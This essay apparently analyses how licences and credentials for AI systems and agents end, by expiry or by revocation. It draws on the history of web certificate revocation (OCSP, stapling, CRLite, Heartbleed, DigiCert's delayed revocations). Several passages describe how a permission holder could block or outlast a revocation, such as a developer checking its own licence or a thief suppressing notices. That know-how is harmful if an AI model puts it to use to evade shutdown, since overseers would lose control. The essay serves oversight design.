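# Expiry and revocation as ways of withdrawing permission from AI systems

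## Two ways to end a permission

A permission for an AI system is a licence, authorisation or credential required to train the system, run it or give it access to some resource. Permissions sometimes have to end, because a model that passed its tests can later turn out to be dangerous. There are two basic ways to end one. Under revocation, the permission lasts until the body that granted it withdraws it. Under default expiry, it ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. A passport expires after a fixed number of years, whereas a bank's licence usually lasts until a regulator takes it away.

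The issuer is the body that grants, renews or withdraws a permission, and the holder is the company, person or system that has it. The relying party, which may be a machine, checks the permission before acting on it.

### Who grants AI permissions and who checks them

A government could require a permission at each stage of building a large AI model. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) distinguished between assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it to users. In his example, based on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model in one of them and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also considered a single licence for the whole process. He named the US Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency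 as possible issuers.

Congress has created no such licence. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these measures as licensing in practice, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026) from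 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with rather different politics. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covers or whether a clearance ever expires.

Two other permissions have published rules. Many foreign sales of advanced AI chips need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports. In the European Union, independent testing organisations called notified bodies will certify some of the AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. The duties behind those certificates will not apply to stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

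Much smaller permissions are granted constantly. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, often needs a credential for each tool it uses. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, an authorization server issues the agent's software an access token, a string of characters that stands for a permission. The server that runs the tool accepts requests that include the token. Many developers instead give the agent a long-lived key, which NIST, the US standards institute, observes is often the fastest way to get an agent working. NIST also notes that anyone who obtains such a key can use it.

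The tool's server is a full relying party because it can refuse access. A data centre could play the same role for a training licence. Deployment is harder, because a company that runs its model on its own machines both holds the permission and controls whether the model keeps running. Unless a cloud provider or a chip checks the permission, the issuer depends on the company to turn off its own product.

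### What happens if nobody acts

A permission has default expiry if it ends without anyone acting. If it continues until someone ends it, it relies on revocation, whatever the law calls it.

Suppose a regulator licenses a model on 1 January. On 1 March, outside testers show that the model will guide a novice through an attack on a water utility's control systems, something the original tests missed. Most of the regulator's small staff is busy with another company, and the developer has good lawyers and several thousand business customers.

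If the licence has no end date, the regulator has to act to end it. Its staff must reproduce the finding, show that it meets the legal ground for withdrawal, and write an order that will survive in court. The developer has to prove nothing, and it can dispute the test, offer a partial fix, or ask a judge to suspend the order while the case runs. The model can lawfully stay on for as long as this takes. The exposure is the time between the event that should end a permission and the permission actually ending, and here it has no upper limit.

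If the same licence instead has a six-month term, it ends on 30 June. Nothing happens on 1 March under this design either, and unless the regulator can also revoke the licence, the model will run for another four months. Expiry is therefore no use in an emergency. But by the end of June the developer must have applied for renewal and shown that the model meets the conditions, and the regulator can take the March finding into account. If the regulator is still short of staff and makes no decision, the model is switched off. A lawsuit also helps the developer less than under the first design, because a judge who suspends a refusal to renew does not grant a new licence by doing so.

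But suppose the testers were wrong and the model is sound. If its permission has no end date, a slow regulator does no harm. If the permission expires after six months unless renewed, the same delay shuts down a good product, along with whatever customers have built on it. Inaction therefore leaves a dangerous system running under revocation and shuts down a sound one under default expiry, and neither default prevents both errors. Which error is worse depends on how bad the danger is, how many people rely on the system, and how often the issuer will be late.

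Another objection to expiry is that a hostile issuer could abuse it. An official normally has to state a ground to revoke a permission, but may be able to let one expire just by not answering a renewal request. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, and expiry would give such a president a new opportunity each time a permission came up for renewal. A duty to give reasons for refusal would help, but only if silence counts as a refusal that the holder can challenge.

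Actual rules often mix the two designs. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, the part of the EU's AI Act on certificates, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI covered by existing product legislation and four years for a list of other high-risk uses. The provider can apply for an extension, which depends on a new assessment. If a notified body finds before then that a system doesn't meet the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate and give reasons, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The burden of proof is therefore on the notified body during the term and shifts to the provider at the end. Export licences from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also generally last four years, and a holder who wants longer must justify the request in writing, but BIS has more discretion during the term because it can revoke any licence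 "without notice".

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides only for revocation. A developer would need no licence to start. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a large company to shut a system down after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so the March finding in the invented case would not by itself justify an order. Once an order is issued, the defaults favour the government. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The petition fails if the Secretary has not answered after five days.

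A proposal can easily omit the default, which is what happens to a permission if nobody acts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, described a deployment licence that would be "granted and sustained" if the deployer demonstrated compliance with safety standards. That puts the burden of proof on the licence holder, but it does not settle what happens in a year when nobody asks for the demonstration. A minor clause can also reverse a default. Some licensing laws keep an old licence in force while a renewal application is pending, so a licence with a printed end date can continue past that date for as long as the issuer delays.

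### End dates that do something else

Several arrangements have a date in them and look like default expiry, but give a different answer when nobody acts.

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put one on a restriction in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The programme would end after seven years "unless renewed by Congress". The ban on deployment has no end date of its own, but developers could hardly breach a duty to join a programme that no longer exists, so they would presumably be free to deploy if Congress did nothing. The end date therefore favours developers, since a company that dislikes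 the tests only has to wait for the programme to end.

A deadline for the reviewer also tends to leave the holder free to proceed if the reviewer misses it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that Mitt Romney introduced that December, would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had to notify the office before deploying a model, and the office would have had 90 days to finish any review. The head of the office could then have prohibited deployment, and the bill would have barred only models that the office had prohibited. If the understaffed regulator from the invented case ran this office and missed the deadline, there would be no prohibition and the developer could deploy the model. Under default expiry, the same failure would have taken the model off the market.

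A commercial subscription that renews automatically has a term, often a month, and a renewal date, but it continues until the customer cancels, so it ends by revocation. Agents' credentials can come to work the same way. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, to limit the damage when one leaks. Some tasks take longer than a token lasts, however, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that the 2026 version documents how an agent's software can request refresh tokens, which it can exchange for new access tokens as the old ones run out. The authorization server can still refuse, and if it stops responding, access ends with the current token, so this is formally default expiry. But if the server grants every request automatically, no person ever reconsiders whether the agent should have access. "Nobody acts" therefore has to mean that nobody makes a judgement, since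 software can go on renewing access for years.

### Holding under pressure

Expiry and revocation both work when everyone agrees that a system should stop. Withdrawal is harder when the holder is losing money, its customers are complaining, and people have started lobbying a minister. A design works under pressure if it withdraws permission in time, even when the holder has an interest in continuing, and nobody reverses the withdrawal for reasons unrelated to the danger.

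"In time" means before the harm that the withdrawal was supposed to prevent, so a six-month term that runs out in June has failed if somebody attacked the water utility in May. The holder's interest matters because many holders lose nothing when a permission is withdrawn. A developer giving up the licence for a model it had already retired is little evidence that the design works. Reversal matters too, but it depends on the reason. Suppose the regulator in the invented case revokes the licence on 3 March and restores it on 20 March. The design worked if the regulator restored the licence because the developer had fixed the fault and new tests confirmed it, but not if it did so because customers had complained to the minister.

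Wrongly withdrawing permission from sound systems also matters, though less directly. If a scheme keeps switching off good products because its staff are behind, people will soon demand automatic extensions, which protect dangerous models as well as sound ones.

AI permissions have a short record, so much of the evidence has to come from older kinds of permission. Web certificates are useful because each has an end date, its issuer can also revoke it early, and website owners very much dislike being cut off. A certificate is a signed, dated statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust for the purpose, issues it, and the visitor's browser checks it. Certificates differ from AI permits mainly in what has to be checked at renewal. For most certificates, software can check in seconds whether the applicant still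 controls the website. Experts need weeks to work out whether a model has become dangerous, and they may well disagree. Certificates are therefore better evidence on whether a withdrawal reaches the parties that rely on the permission than on whether an issuer will dare to refuse a renewal.

The history of sunset clauses is relevant to how often an agency would refuse to renew a permission. Legislatures have attached these clauses to laws and agencies for decades, and the people who benefit from those laws and agencies lobby to keep them. The record therefore shows how often legislatures let them expire despite that pressure, when doing so requires no action. But a legislature can renew for any reason, and often does so inside a larger bill about something else. A licensing agency decides on one holder at a time, under stated criteria, and has to expect that the holder will challenge a refusal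 in court.

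## Making a revocation reach everyone who must obey it

A certificate authority cannot alter a certificate after issuing it. The website keeps a copy and sends it to every visitor. After a revocation, that copy still has a valid signature and a future expiry date, so the browser needs another source of information about the revocation. Engineers have been trying to provide one since the 1990s, and most of the problems they met would also arise with AI permits.

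Revocation is urgent when a website's private key is stolen. The website uses this key, which matches its certificate, to prove its identity. If a thief copies the key and can also redirect a victim's traffic, perhaps by running the Wi-Fi network in a café, the thief can pose as the website, and the victim's browser will show nothing wrong. The website's owner wants the certificate revoked, but the thief will try to keep notice of the revocation from reaching the browser. An AI developer that wants to keep running a model after losing its licence would have the same motive to block the notice.

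### Lists and live queries

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, a signed file in which an authority publishes the serial numbers of the unexpired certificates it has revoked. Each certificate contains the web address of the list that covers it. Before accepting a certificate, the browser should download the list, check the authority's signature and the list's dates, and look for the certificate's serial number.

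Certificate revocation lists can be very large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 of them every day for six months. Half were smaller than a kilobyte, but the small lists covered few certificates. For the median certificate the list was 51 kilobytes, and the largest, from Apple, was 76 megabytes and had over 2.6 million entries. A browser that followed the procedure would download the whole list before showing the page, to check one serial number.

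A revocation list also goes out of date. Each list gives a date for its next update, and a browser may reuse its saved copy until then. Geoff Huston examined one in April 2026 for APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026). It came from Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues more certificates than any other authority, and its next update was due nine days after it was issued. A browser that downloaded the list on the day it was issued could keep accepting a newly revoked certificate for up to nine days.

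The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999, replaced the download with a query. The browser sends the authority one serial number, and the authority returns a short signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This solved the size problem but created several others. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, reported on his blog, ImperialViolet (2012), that the median successful query took about 300 milliseconds and the mean nearly a second, a noticeable wait before a page can load. The authority could also see from each query which website somebody was visiting, and it had to answer every query. By the start of 2025 Let's Encrypt was receiving about 340 billion queries a month, or 140,000 a second. Its director told the security researcher Scott Helme that saved copies on a delivery network answered most of them, but some 18,000 a second still reached Let's Encrypt's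 own servers.

The answers weren't really live, either, because authorities save money by signing them in advance and letting others store them. Ristić (2025) surveyed several popular authorities in *The Slow Death of OCSP* and found that all of them signed answers valid for about seven days. A thief can keep a "good" answer from before the revocation and present it until it expires, so in the worst case a query revealed a revocation hardly sooner than a list did.

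### When no answer comes

The authority's server is sometimes down, or the network drops the query. A browser can then soft-fail, which means treating the certificate as valid, or hard-fail, which means refusing the connection. Browsers mostly chose to soft-fail, and Ristić traces the choice to how late they began sending queries. Internet Explorer did not turn on queries by default until 2006, and Firefox followed in 2008. Authorities had little traffic until then and neglected their servers, which performed badly once the queries came. A browser that hard-failed would have blocked legitimate websites whenever an authority's server failed to respond, and users would have blamed the browser.

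Langley argued in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), and again in its *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), that this made the check useless, comparing it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key, a thief has to sit between the victim and the website, and from there the thief can usually also block the victim's query to the authority. The browser waits, gives up and accepts the certificate. The check therefore fails during an attack and works at other times, when the certificate is almost always fine.

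Kirk Hall disagreed in 2017, arguing on the mailing list where authorities and browser makers discuss their rules that browsers should turn soft-fail checking back on. Even if 10% of queries got no timely answer, he wrote, a "revoked" answer to the other 90% would make users much safer. Replying for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Markham (2017) quoted the seat-belt line in *Certificate lifetimes*. The thief chooses which queries fail, so the success rate on a normal day is almost no guide to the success rate during an attack. Hall's sum would be right if queries failed at random.

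GRC, a software company, raised a better objection in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* It argued that not all attackers can block the query, and that soft-fail would stop those who can't. Langley had partly conceded this in 2012, writing that online checks can be effective if the attacker is close to the website's server and far from the victim. But an attacker in that position can also trick other authorities into issuing new certificates for the same site, so revoking one achieves little. GRC also argued that a browser might have saved a revocation list before the attack began. According to ImperialViolet (2014), this was unlikely in practice, because browsers preferred the much smaller query, which covers only one certificate.

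Soft-fail checking probably stops some attackers, but nobody knows how many. In 2022, Bruhner, Linnarsson and colleagues reported in *Changing of the Guards* that they knew of no published measurement of how often attackers exploit revoked certificates. Researchers have measured quite well whether revocations arrive, but they have done very little to measure the harm that follows when revocations don't arrive.

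Liu and colleagues preferred hard-fail. They thought it would warn users honestly and press certificate authorities to fix unreliable servers, and noted that ordinary delivery networks could share the load because revocation answers are small signed files. But hard-fail gives attackers a reason to target an authority's server, since knocking it offline also blocks access to every website that depends on it. Hard-fail also causes problems on hotel and airport networks, which block internet access, including the revocation query, until the user logs in through a web page.

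The same researchers tested how browsers handled revocation. They made their own certificates, got the browsers to trust them, and ran 244 configurations on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser's default settings made it both check every certificate and reject a certificate when it could not find out whether it had been revoked. Internet Explorer 11 came closest. None of the phone browsers they tested checked for revocation at all.

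### Letting the website carry the proof

In a method called stapling, the website's server fetches the signed answer from the authority every few days and sends it to visitors with the certificate. Their browsers no longer have to contact the authority, which removes most of the delay, nearly all the load and the privacy problem.

Stapling does nothing about soft-fail. A thief with a stolen key can run their own server and leave the answer off. Browsers that accept certificates without an attached answer will accept the thief's too, and they can't easily be stricter because most honest websites don't attach an answer either. In late March 2015, Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates came from websites whose servers all supported stapling. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* had put the share at 24% a year earlier, using a different survey and a looser count, but a missing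 answer was normal by either figure. The two Android browsers that Liu and colleagues tested requested a stapled answer but connected even when it was marked "revoked".

A 2015 standard called Must-Staple would have closed the gap. The certificate would contain an instruction to reject it unless a fresh answer came attached, so the thief could no longer leave the answer off. Firefox supported it, but Chrome and Safari never did. Ristić suspects that poor support for stapling in the most popular web server software put their makers off. Helme says website owners weren't keen either, because their sites would go down whenever the authority's server stayed down until the last answer expired.

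With Must-Staple, a certificate is only good for as long as its latest attached answer. If answers last seven days, the website has to get a new signed and dated answer from the authority every week or stop working. The engineers meant to repair revocation, but the result is in effect a certificate with a one-week term. Alden (2025), in *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure*, observed that this repeats the way certificates already work.

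### Chrome's short list

In 2012, Chrome stopped making routine OCSP queries when connecting to a site. Instead, Google's software collects the authorities' revocation lists, selects some of the entries and sends them to every copy of Chrome in the background. To block the list, the thief in the café would have to cut the victim's laptop off from Google's updates from the moment of the revocation until the attack, which is far harder than dropping one query.

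Google limited Chrome's list of revoked certificates to 250 kilobytes, so it had to leave most revocations out. Liu and colleagues compared 300 versions of the list with the certificate authorities' own lists and found that Chrome's had included 41,105 of about 11.5 million revoked certificates, or roughly one in 280. That measure is slightly unfair, because owners revoke many certificates for administrative reasons, with no sign of theft, and Netcraft describes Chrome's list as covering only the most important revocations. But Chrome's list also omitted most revocations for the most popular websites, which a selection by importance should have included. Liu and colleagues counted 392 revoked certificates belonging to the thousand most popular domains, and only 41 had appeared in Chrome's list. Much of the gap came from whole lists that Google left out, since only about a tenth of the authorities'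 lists had ever contributed an entry.

Chrome's list was reasonably quick to add the revocations that it did include. About 60% appeared within a day and over 90% within two days, not counting the time each copy of Chrome took to fetch the update. Google also removed some entries before the certificates expired, a median of 187 days early, which in effect made those certificates valid again in Chrome.

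The list seems to have kept shrinking since its peak of nearly 25,000 entries in the spring of 2014. By March 2015 it had lost more than a third of them. When Huston fetched it for APNIC with a public tool, he found 1,081 entries, fewer than the 1,562 on the single Let's Encrypt list he had examined. He wasn't certain that the tool reads exactly what Chrome uses. If it does, Chrome, which he estimates has 80% of the market, ignores nearly all revocations.

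### Heartbleed

In April 2014 a very large number of certificates needed revoking at once because of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL. The bug let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, as often as they liked. The memory sometimes contained the server's private key, and OpenSSL kept no record of the intrusion, so the owner of an affected website had to assume that somebody had the key. Besides patching the software, the owner had to get a new certificate with a new key and ask the authority to revoke the old one.

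In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the internet to follow the certificates of the million most popular domains. They identified 107,712 certificates whose keys the Heartbleed bug could have exposed. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had not replaced 73% of these certificates and had not revoked over 87%. Even when owners replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, so a thief who had its key could have kept using it until it expired, which for some certificates would have been in 2020.

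*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports even worse figures for popular websites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, a sample that left out the most diligent owners. Only 10% of these sites replaced their certificates within the month. Of those, 19% also revoked the old certificate, and 14% reused the old, possibly stolen, key in the new one and so gained nothing.

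Zhang and colleagues found that 95% of the revocation lists they downloaded were less than a day old, so the authorities' publishing schedule did not cause the delay. Revocations dropped sharply every weekend, which suggests that people caused it, either the owners who had to request revocation or the authorities' staff. An AI regulator could revoke a licence without waiting for the holder to request it, so the figures for slow owners don't carry over directly, but the technical problems do. Cloudflare, which runs part of the web's delivery infrastructure, replaced all the certificates it managed for its customers and had the old ones revoked together. The revocation list of its main authority, GlobalSign, grew from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare estimated that downloads of the list added 40 gigabits per second to the world's internet traffic, which at average prices would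 cost about $400,000 a month. Cloudflare's *Heartbleed Revisited* later described major disruption to the company's own systems and reported that most of the downloads came from computers running Microsoft Windows.

Those computers caused the congestion by checking the list, while software that ignored revocations caused none. If the load on a delivery system grows with the number of revocations, the system can work well for years and then fail in a month with many revocations, when everybody needs it.

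### Sending Firefox the complete list

The industry eventually abandoned live queries and returned to revocation lists. In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Browser makers now collect and process the lists for their users.

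Mozilla had long accepted Langley's criticism. Its plan for revocation quotes the seat-belt line, warns that an attacker can suppress a stapled answer, and proposes collecting revocations centrally. The result, CRLite, is the best reply to the claim that revocation doesn't work. It reaches the browser ahead of time, as Chrome's list does, so a thief has no query to block, but it is also meant to be complete, which Chrome's list is not.

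Sending browsers a full list of revoked certificates became possible for two reasons. First, browser makers began requiring certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs, a practice that became widespread in 2018, and later to register the addresses of their revocation lists. Before that, nobody could assemble a full set of lists, according to *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025). Second, CRLite made the data much smaller. It builds on the Bloom filter, a compact table for testing whether an item belongs to a set. The table never misses a revoked certificate, but it sometimes flags a good one by mistake. Because Mozilla knows from the logs which certificates exist, it can find those mistakes in advance and send corrections with the table. APNIC reports that 6.7 gigabytes of certificate data were reduced to a 1.3-megabyte filter. Mozilla's first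 attempt, which began in 2020, was still too bulky to distribute. A more efficient version went into desktop Firefox in April 2025.

This answers Langley's argument about queries, solves the privacy problem and removes most of the delay, but it may not work reliably. On 21 April 2026 Huston had Let's Encrypt issue a certificate for a test website and then revoked it. He confirmed that the serial number was on the authority's published list, waited 48 hours and visited the site. Firefox 148 accepted the certificate, and so did current versions of Chrome and Safari. He could not explain why. A slow update at Mozilla, an old filter on his computer or a gap in coverage would all produce the same result, and a test of one certificate can't show how often it happens. Still, this was an ordinary revocation by the largest authority, which CRLite should catch.

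CRLite also helps only the software that Mozilla controls. It launched on desktop computers alone, and Helme doubts that it will ever suit devices much weaker than a good phone. Many programs other than browsers check certificates too, but Alden found that on Linux they have no shared revocation list and many do not check for revocation at all. A user asked three software projects to provide a shared list, and each replied that the job was outside its scope. CRLite therefore makes revocation work where one organisation collects the revocations, writes the software that checks them and can update every copy, but most of the old problems remain elsewhere on the web.

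### Conditions for a revocation to arrive

The issuer needs a way to reach every relying party. Mozilla can reach the copies of Firefox that fetch its updates, but nobody has a list of the Linux programs that accept certificates. If an AI agent uses one key for an email account, a code repository and a payment service, and the issuer tells only two of them that the key has been revoked, the agent can still use the third. A regulator that licenses AI models would likewise need a register of the cloud providers that run each model, and would need it before an emergency.

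A revocation also has to travel by a route that the permission holder does not control. OCSP failed because its queries crossed a network that the thief could interfere with, and ordinary stapling failed because it relied on the thief's own server to deliver the revocation. A developer that runs a licensed model on its own machines is even better placed to block a revocation than the thief in the café, since it would be checking on itself. If the regulator in the earlier example sends its revocations straight to an independent cloud provider, they do not pass through the developer's systems.

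Finally, the relying party has to refuse when it can't get current revocation information. Sending lists in advance makes this rarer, but the relying party still needs a rule for when it happens. A cloud provider whose copy of the regulator's list is three months old can either keep running all its models or stop them all. If it keeps running them, anyone who can interrupt the updates can defeat a revocation. If it stops them, a fault at the regulator can shut down hundreds of sound models. Browser makers had the same objection to hard-fail.

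Hard-fail is more practical where one organisation both issues credentials and runs the systems that accept them. Ristić expects that OCSP may survive inside private networks, possibly with strict live checks. Many agent credentials are also issued by a company's own server and accepted by its own tools, so the company can require a live check for every request. If the checking system breaks, the company's staff can fix it, and the damage stays mostly within the company.

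Refusing when there is no fresh answer also makes permission expire unless it is renewed. Suppose a cloud provider may run a model only if it has a signed statement from the regulator, less than seven days old, that the licence is still in force. Even if the licence has no end date, the permission runs out within a week unless the regulator sends another statement. The holder gains nothing by blocking news of a revocation, because that also blocks the next statement. Langley proposed the same thing for the web in 2011, with certificates that last only a few days. To revoke one, he wrote, "just stop renewing it". In practice a computer would send the regulator's statements automatically, so an official would still have to decide to stop them, as with an agent's automatically refreshed tokens.

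## Carrying out a revocation when the holder resists

A revocation can also fail before any notice goes out, when an issuer with the power and duty to revoke does not do so in time. In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, had to revoke 83,267 certificates within a day and took five days. Rivals and browser makers then questioned the company for months on Mozilla's public bug tracker, so its reasons for the delay are unusually well documented.

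### DigiCert's five days

Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. In one of DigiCert's methods, the applicant proved control by creating a subdomain named after a random string that DigiCert supplied. Industry rules require an underscore before the string. In *DigiCert: Random value in CNAME without underscore prefix*, Rowley, DigiCert's head of compliance, reported that a system introduced in 2019 left out the underscore in some cases.

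DigiCert (2024) told customers that the danger was practically negligible, because the random string would have to match an existing subdomain. A commenter on Rowley's report replied that the underscore also protects services that let anybody create a subdomain under a shared domain. These services reserve names that begin with an underscore so that users can't pass a certificate authority's checks. Without the underscore, a user might have obtained a certificate for somebody else's domain. Another commenter asked whether anyone had done this, and Rowley did not answer in his full report.

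The rules allow 24 hours to revoke a certificate for a fault of this kind. The same deadline once applied to all 15 listed problems, but in 2018 the industry relaxed it for many of the less urgent ones. The reason given in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) was undue harm to customers who couldn't replace a certificate in time.

DigiCert filed its first report at 02:17 UTC on 29 July and wrote that it did not expect to be late. It needed another 20 hours to list the affected certificates. At 22:36 it began notifying the 6,807 customers and counted its 24-hour deadline from then, although some commenters thought the 24 hours had started with the report. Customers had until 19:30 the next day, and DigiCert told them it could not extend the deadline.

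Overnight, companies in telecommunications, cloud services and healthcare replied that they could not replace all their certificates by the deadline. DigiCert spent much of the night and morning discussing this with browser makers. At 11:33 it learned that one customer, Alegeus Technologies, was seeking a court order to block the revocation. The court granted the order at about 19:00, and at 19:52 DigiCert decided to delay revocation until 3 August at the latest. Its software was ready and could have revoked the whole batch in about an hour and a half.

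At first DigiCert intended the delay only for emergencies. On its status page that evening, it invited customers with "exceptional circumstances" to email, and warned that it would revoke the certificates of anyone it had not heard from by 19:30 on 31 July (DigiCert, 2024). About 500 requests arrived. The staff could not sort them while also helping customers replace certificates, so on 1 August DigiCert reversed the default and gave everyone until 3 August unless they confirmed that they had finished. Even if every request came from a different customer, more than nine in ten customers received a delay they had not asked for.

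### Why it was late

The court order explains very little of the delay. It covered 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand of those affected, and DigiCert's talks with browser makers had ended six hours before the court granted it. In the mailing-list discussion that Ladd (2024) began, *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, one participant argued that DigiCert should have revoked all the other certificates on time, while another thought it reasonable to pause while lawyers worked out what the order meant. But in its full report on the delay, posted in the thread that Rowley (2024) began, *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*, DigiCert said the main reason was that 24 hours was too short for most customers.

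DigiCert blamed this on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. In *Third Parties and Certificate Revocations*, Calvano tested this by finding 13,823 of the affected hostnames on public web pages and checking them after the final deadline. He found that 79% had a replacement dated 30 July or earlier, or had switched to an unaffected certificate. By the dates in his results, roughly another eighth got a replacement during the extension, and about 9% still had none when DigiCert revoked the old one. Most of these public sites were therefore quick enough, but internal systems, which Calvano could not see, may have been much slower. The extension helped about an eighth of the sampled hosts, but it also let every customer who had not confirmed a replacement keep a faulty certificate.

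Some customers mistook the email for phishing, and others first heard of the problem on Reddit. Better notices would have helped them, but not the customers who knew about the problem and still couldn't act. DigiCert also had no record of who faced a real emergency. It had been refusing every request for more time, so it had never collected the reasons, and when it changed its mind it had a few hours to judge them all.

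One commenter argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. That would have prevented the court order, since Alegeus needed the notice to sue, but it would also have cut off the many customers who used the notice to replace their certificates within the day. The offer of exceptions seems to have done more damage than the notice. DigiCert concluded that an authority that hints at a possible delay "will immediately be inundated with requests", and large numbers of requests did start arriving after it made the offer.

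Chrome's staff told DigiCert that they had no authority to grant an exception, because the rules belong to the whole industry. They added that they were not demanding any particular course, that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that this delay alone would not lead to a penalty. They later agreed publicly that customers had faced real difficulties. DigiCert could therefore delay revocation at little risk without being granted an exception, and the decision stayed with DigiCert while it was taking calls from its customers.

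### Visible harm and diffuse harm

Revoking a certificate in use immediately harms an identifiable customer, who will complain. Leaving it in place causes harm only if somebody exploits the fault, and the victims are website visitors who don't know they are at risk. Calvano found that about 1.2 million websites loaded something from a host with an affected certificate. *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), a bulletin from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that the revocations could cause disruption. Nobody contacted DigiCert on behalf of the people whose traffic an impostor might be reading. An issuer that responds to the complaints it receives will tend to delay, even when delay is more dangerous.

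The same imbalance affected the court. Alegeus runs a payment platform for health benefits, and its contracts generally required it to give hundreds of clients much more than 24 hours' notice of a certificate change, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). Alegeus asked for a temporary restraining order, which a US court can grant in an emergency without hearing the other side. DigiCert's lawyers say the court granted the order about an hour after Alegeus filed.

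A court considering a temporary restraining order asks whether the applicant faces irreparable harm and is likely to win the case, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides from a meeting in Tokyo, summarises how Alegeus met these tests. According to this summary, Alegeus and millions of consumers would suffer, whereas "No harm will befall CA" (the certificate authority), and a seven-day delay would matter little. The comparison was between the holder and the issuer, and an issuer loses almost nothing by leaving a permission in force. The people whom the revocation was meant to protect were not parties to the case.

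The master contract that Alegeus gave the court also didn't mention revocation. DigiCert's right to revoke was in separate terms that the contract incorporated by reference, and the judge had no need to look for them. DigiCert eventually helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the order, which it did on 3 August.

A reader of the blog post on the Alegeus filing asked what risk there was in delaying these revocations, since Alegeus had shown by suing that it really had authorised its own certificates. The objection is a good one, because an impostor who had exploited the fault would hold a different certificate in the batch and would be unlikely to go to court. Delaying revocation was therefore fairly safe for the 72 certificates, but not for the other 83,195. The holder of an AI licence couldn't use this argument, because a model can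 be dangerous even if its developer is exactly who it claims to be.

Let's Encrypt faced a larger version of the same choice in 2020. Domain owners can publish a record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for them, and a bug had made Let's Encrypt skip some of the required checks of these records. About 3 million certificates were affected and had to be revoked by 5 March. Its head, Josh Aas (posting as jaas), asked browser makers for an exemption in *Let's Encrypt: Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug*. Mozilla replied that it does not grant exemptions and that Let's Encrypt must decide whether revoking would do more harm than waiting.

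Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%, by the deadline and left 1,336,893 in place. It was confident that owners had already replaced nearly all of the ones it revoked, according to its *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), so revoking those would hurt nobody. Another 445 posed the most concrete danger because they belonged to domains whose records forbade Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates at all. It held back on the rest to avoid breaking websites.

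Let's Encrypt argued that visitors who met a million error pages would look for a way to turn off revocation checks and never turn them back on. That risk is real, but it grows with the number of faulty certificates, so an authority could use the argument to excuse its biggest failures. Let's Encrypt acknowledged this and promised a way to replace millions of certificates automatically. It also noted that its certificates last only 90 days. The last of the batch had expired or been revoked by 29 May, twelve weeks after the deadline. The short lifetime limited the damage, but it also made it easier for Let's Encrypt to justify not revoking.

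### Why DigiCert finished

Despite complaints, DigiCert stopped extending the deadline. It set a final date that applied "regardless of circumstances" and finished revoking little more than an hour late, even though some customers still weren't ready. Its firmness was probably due in part to what had just happened to a competitor.

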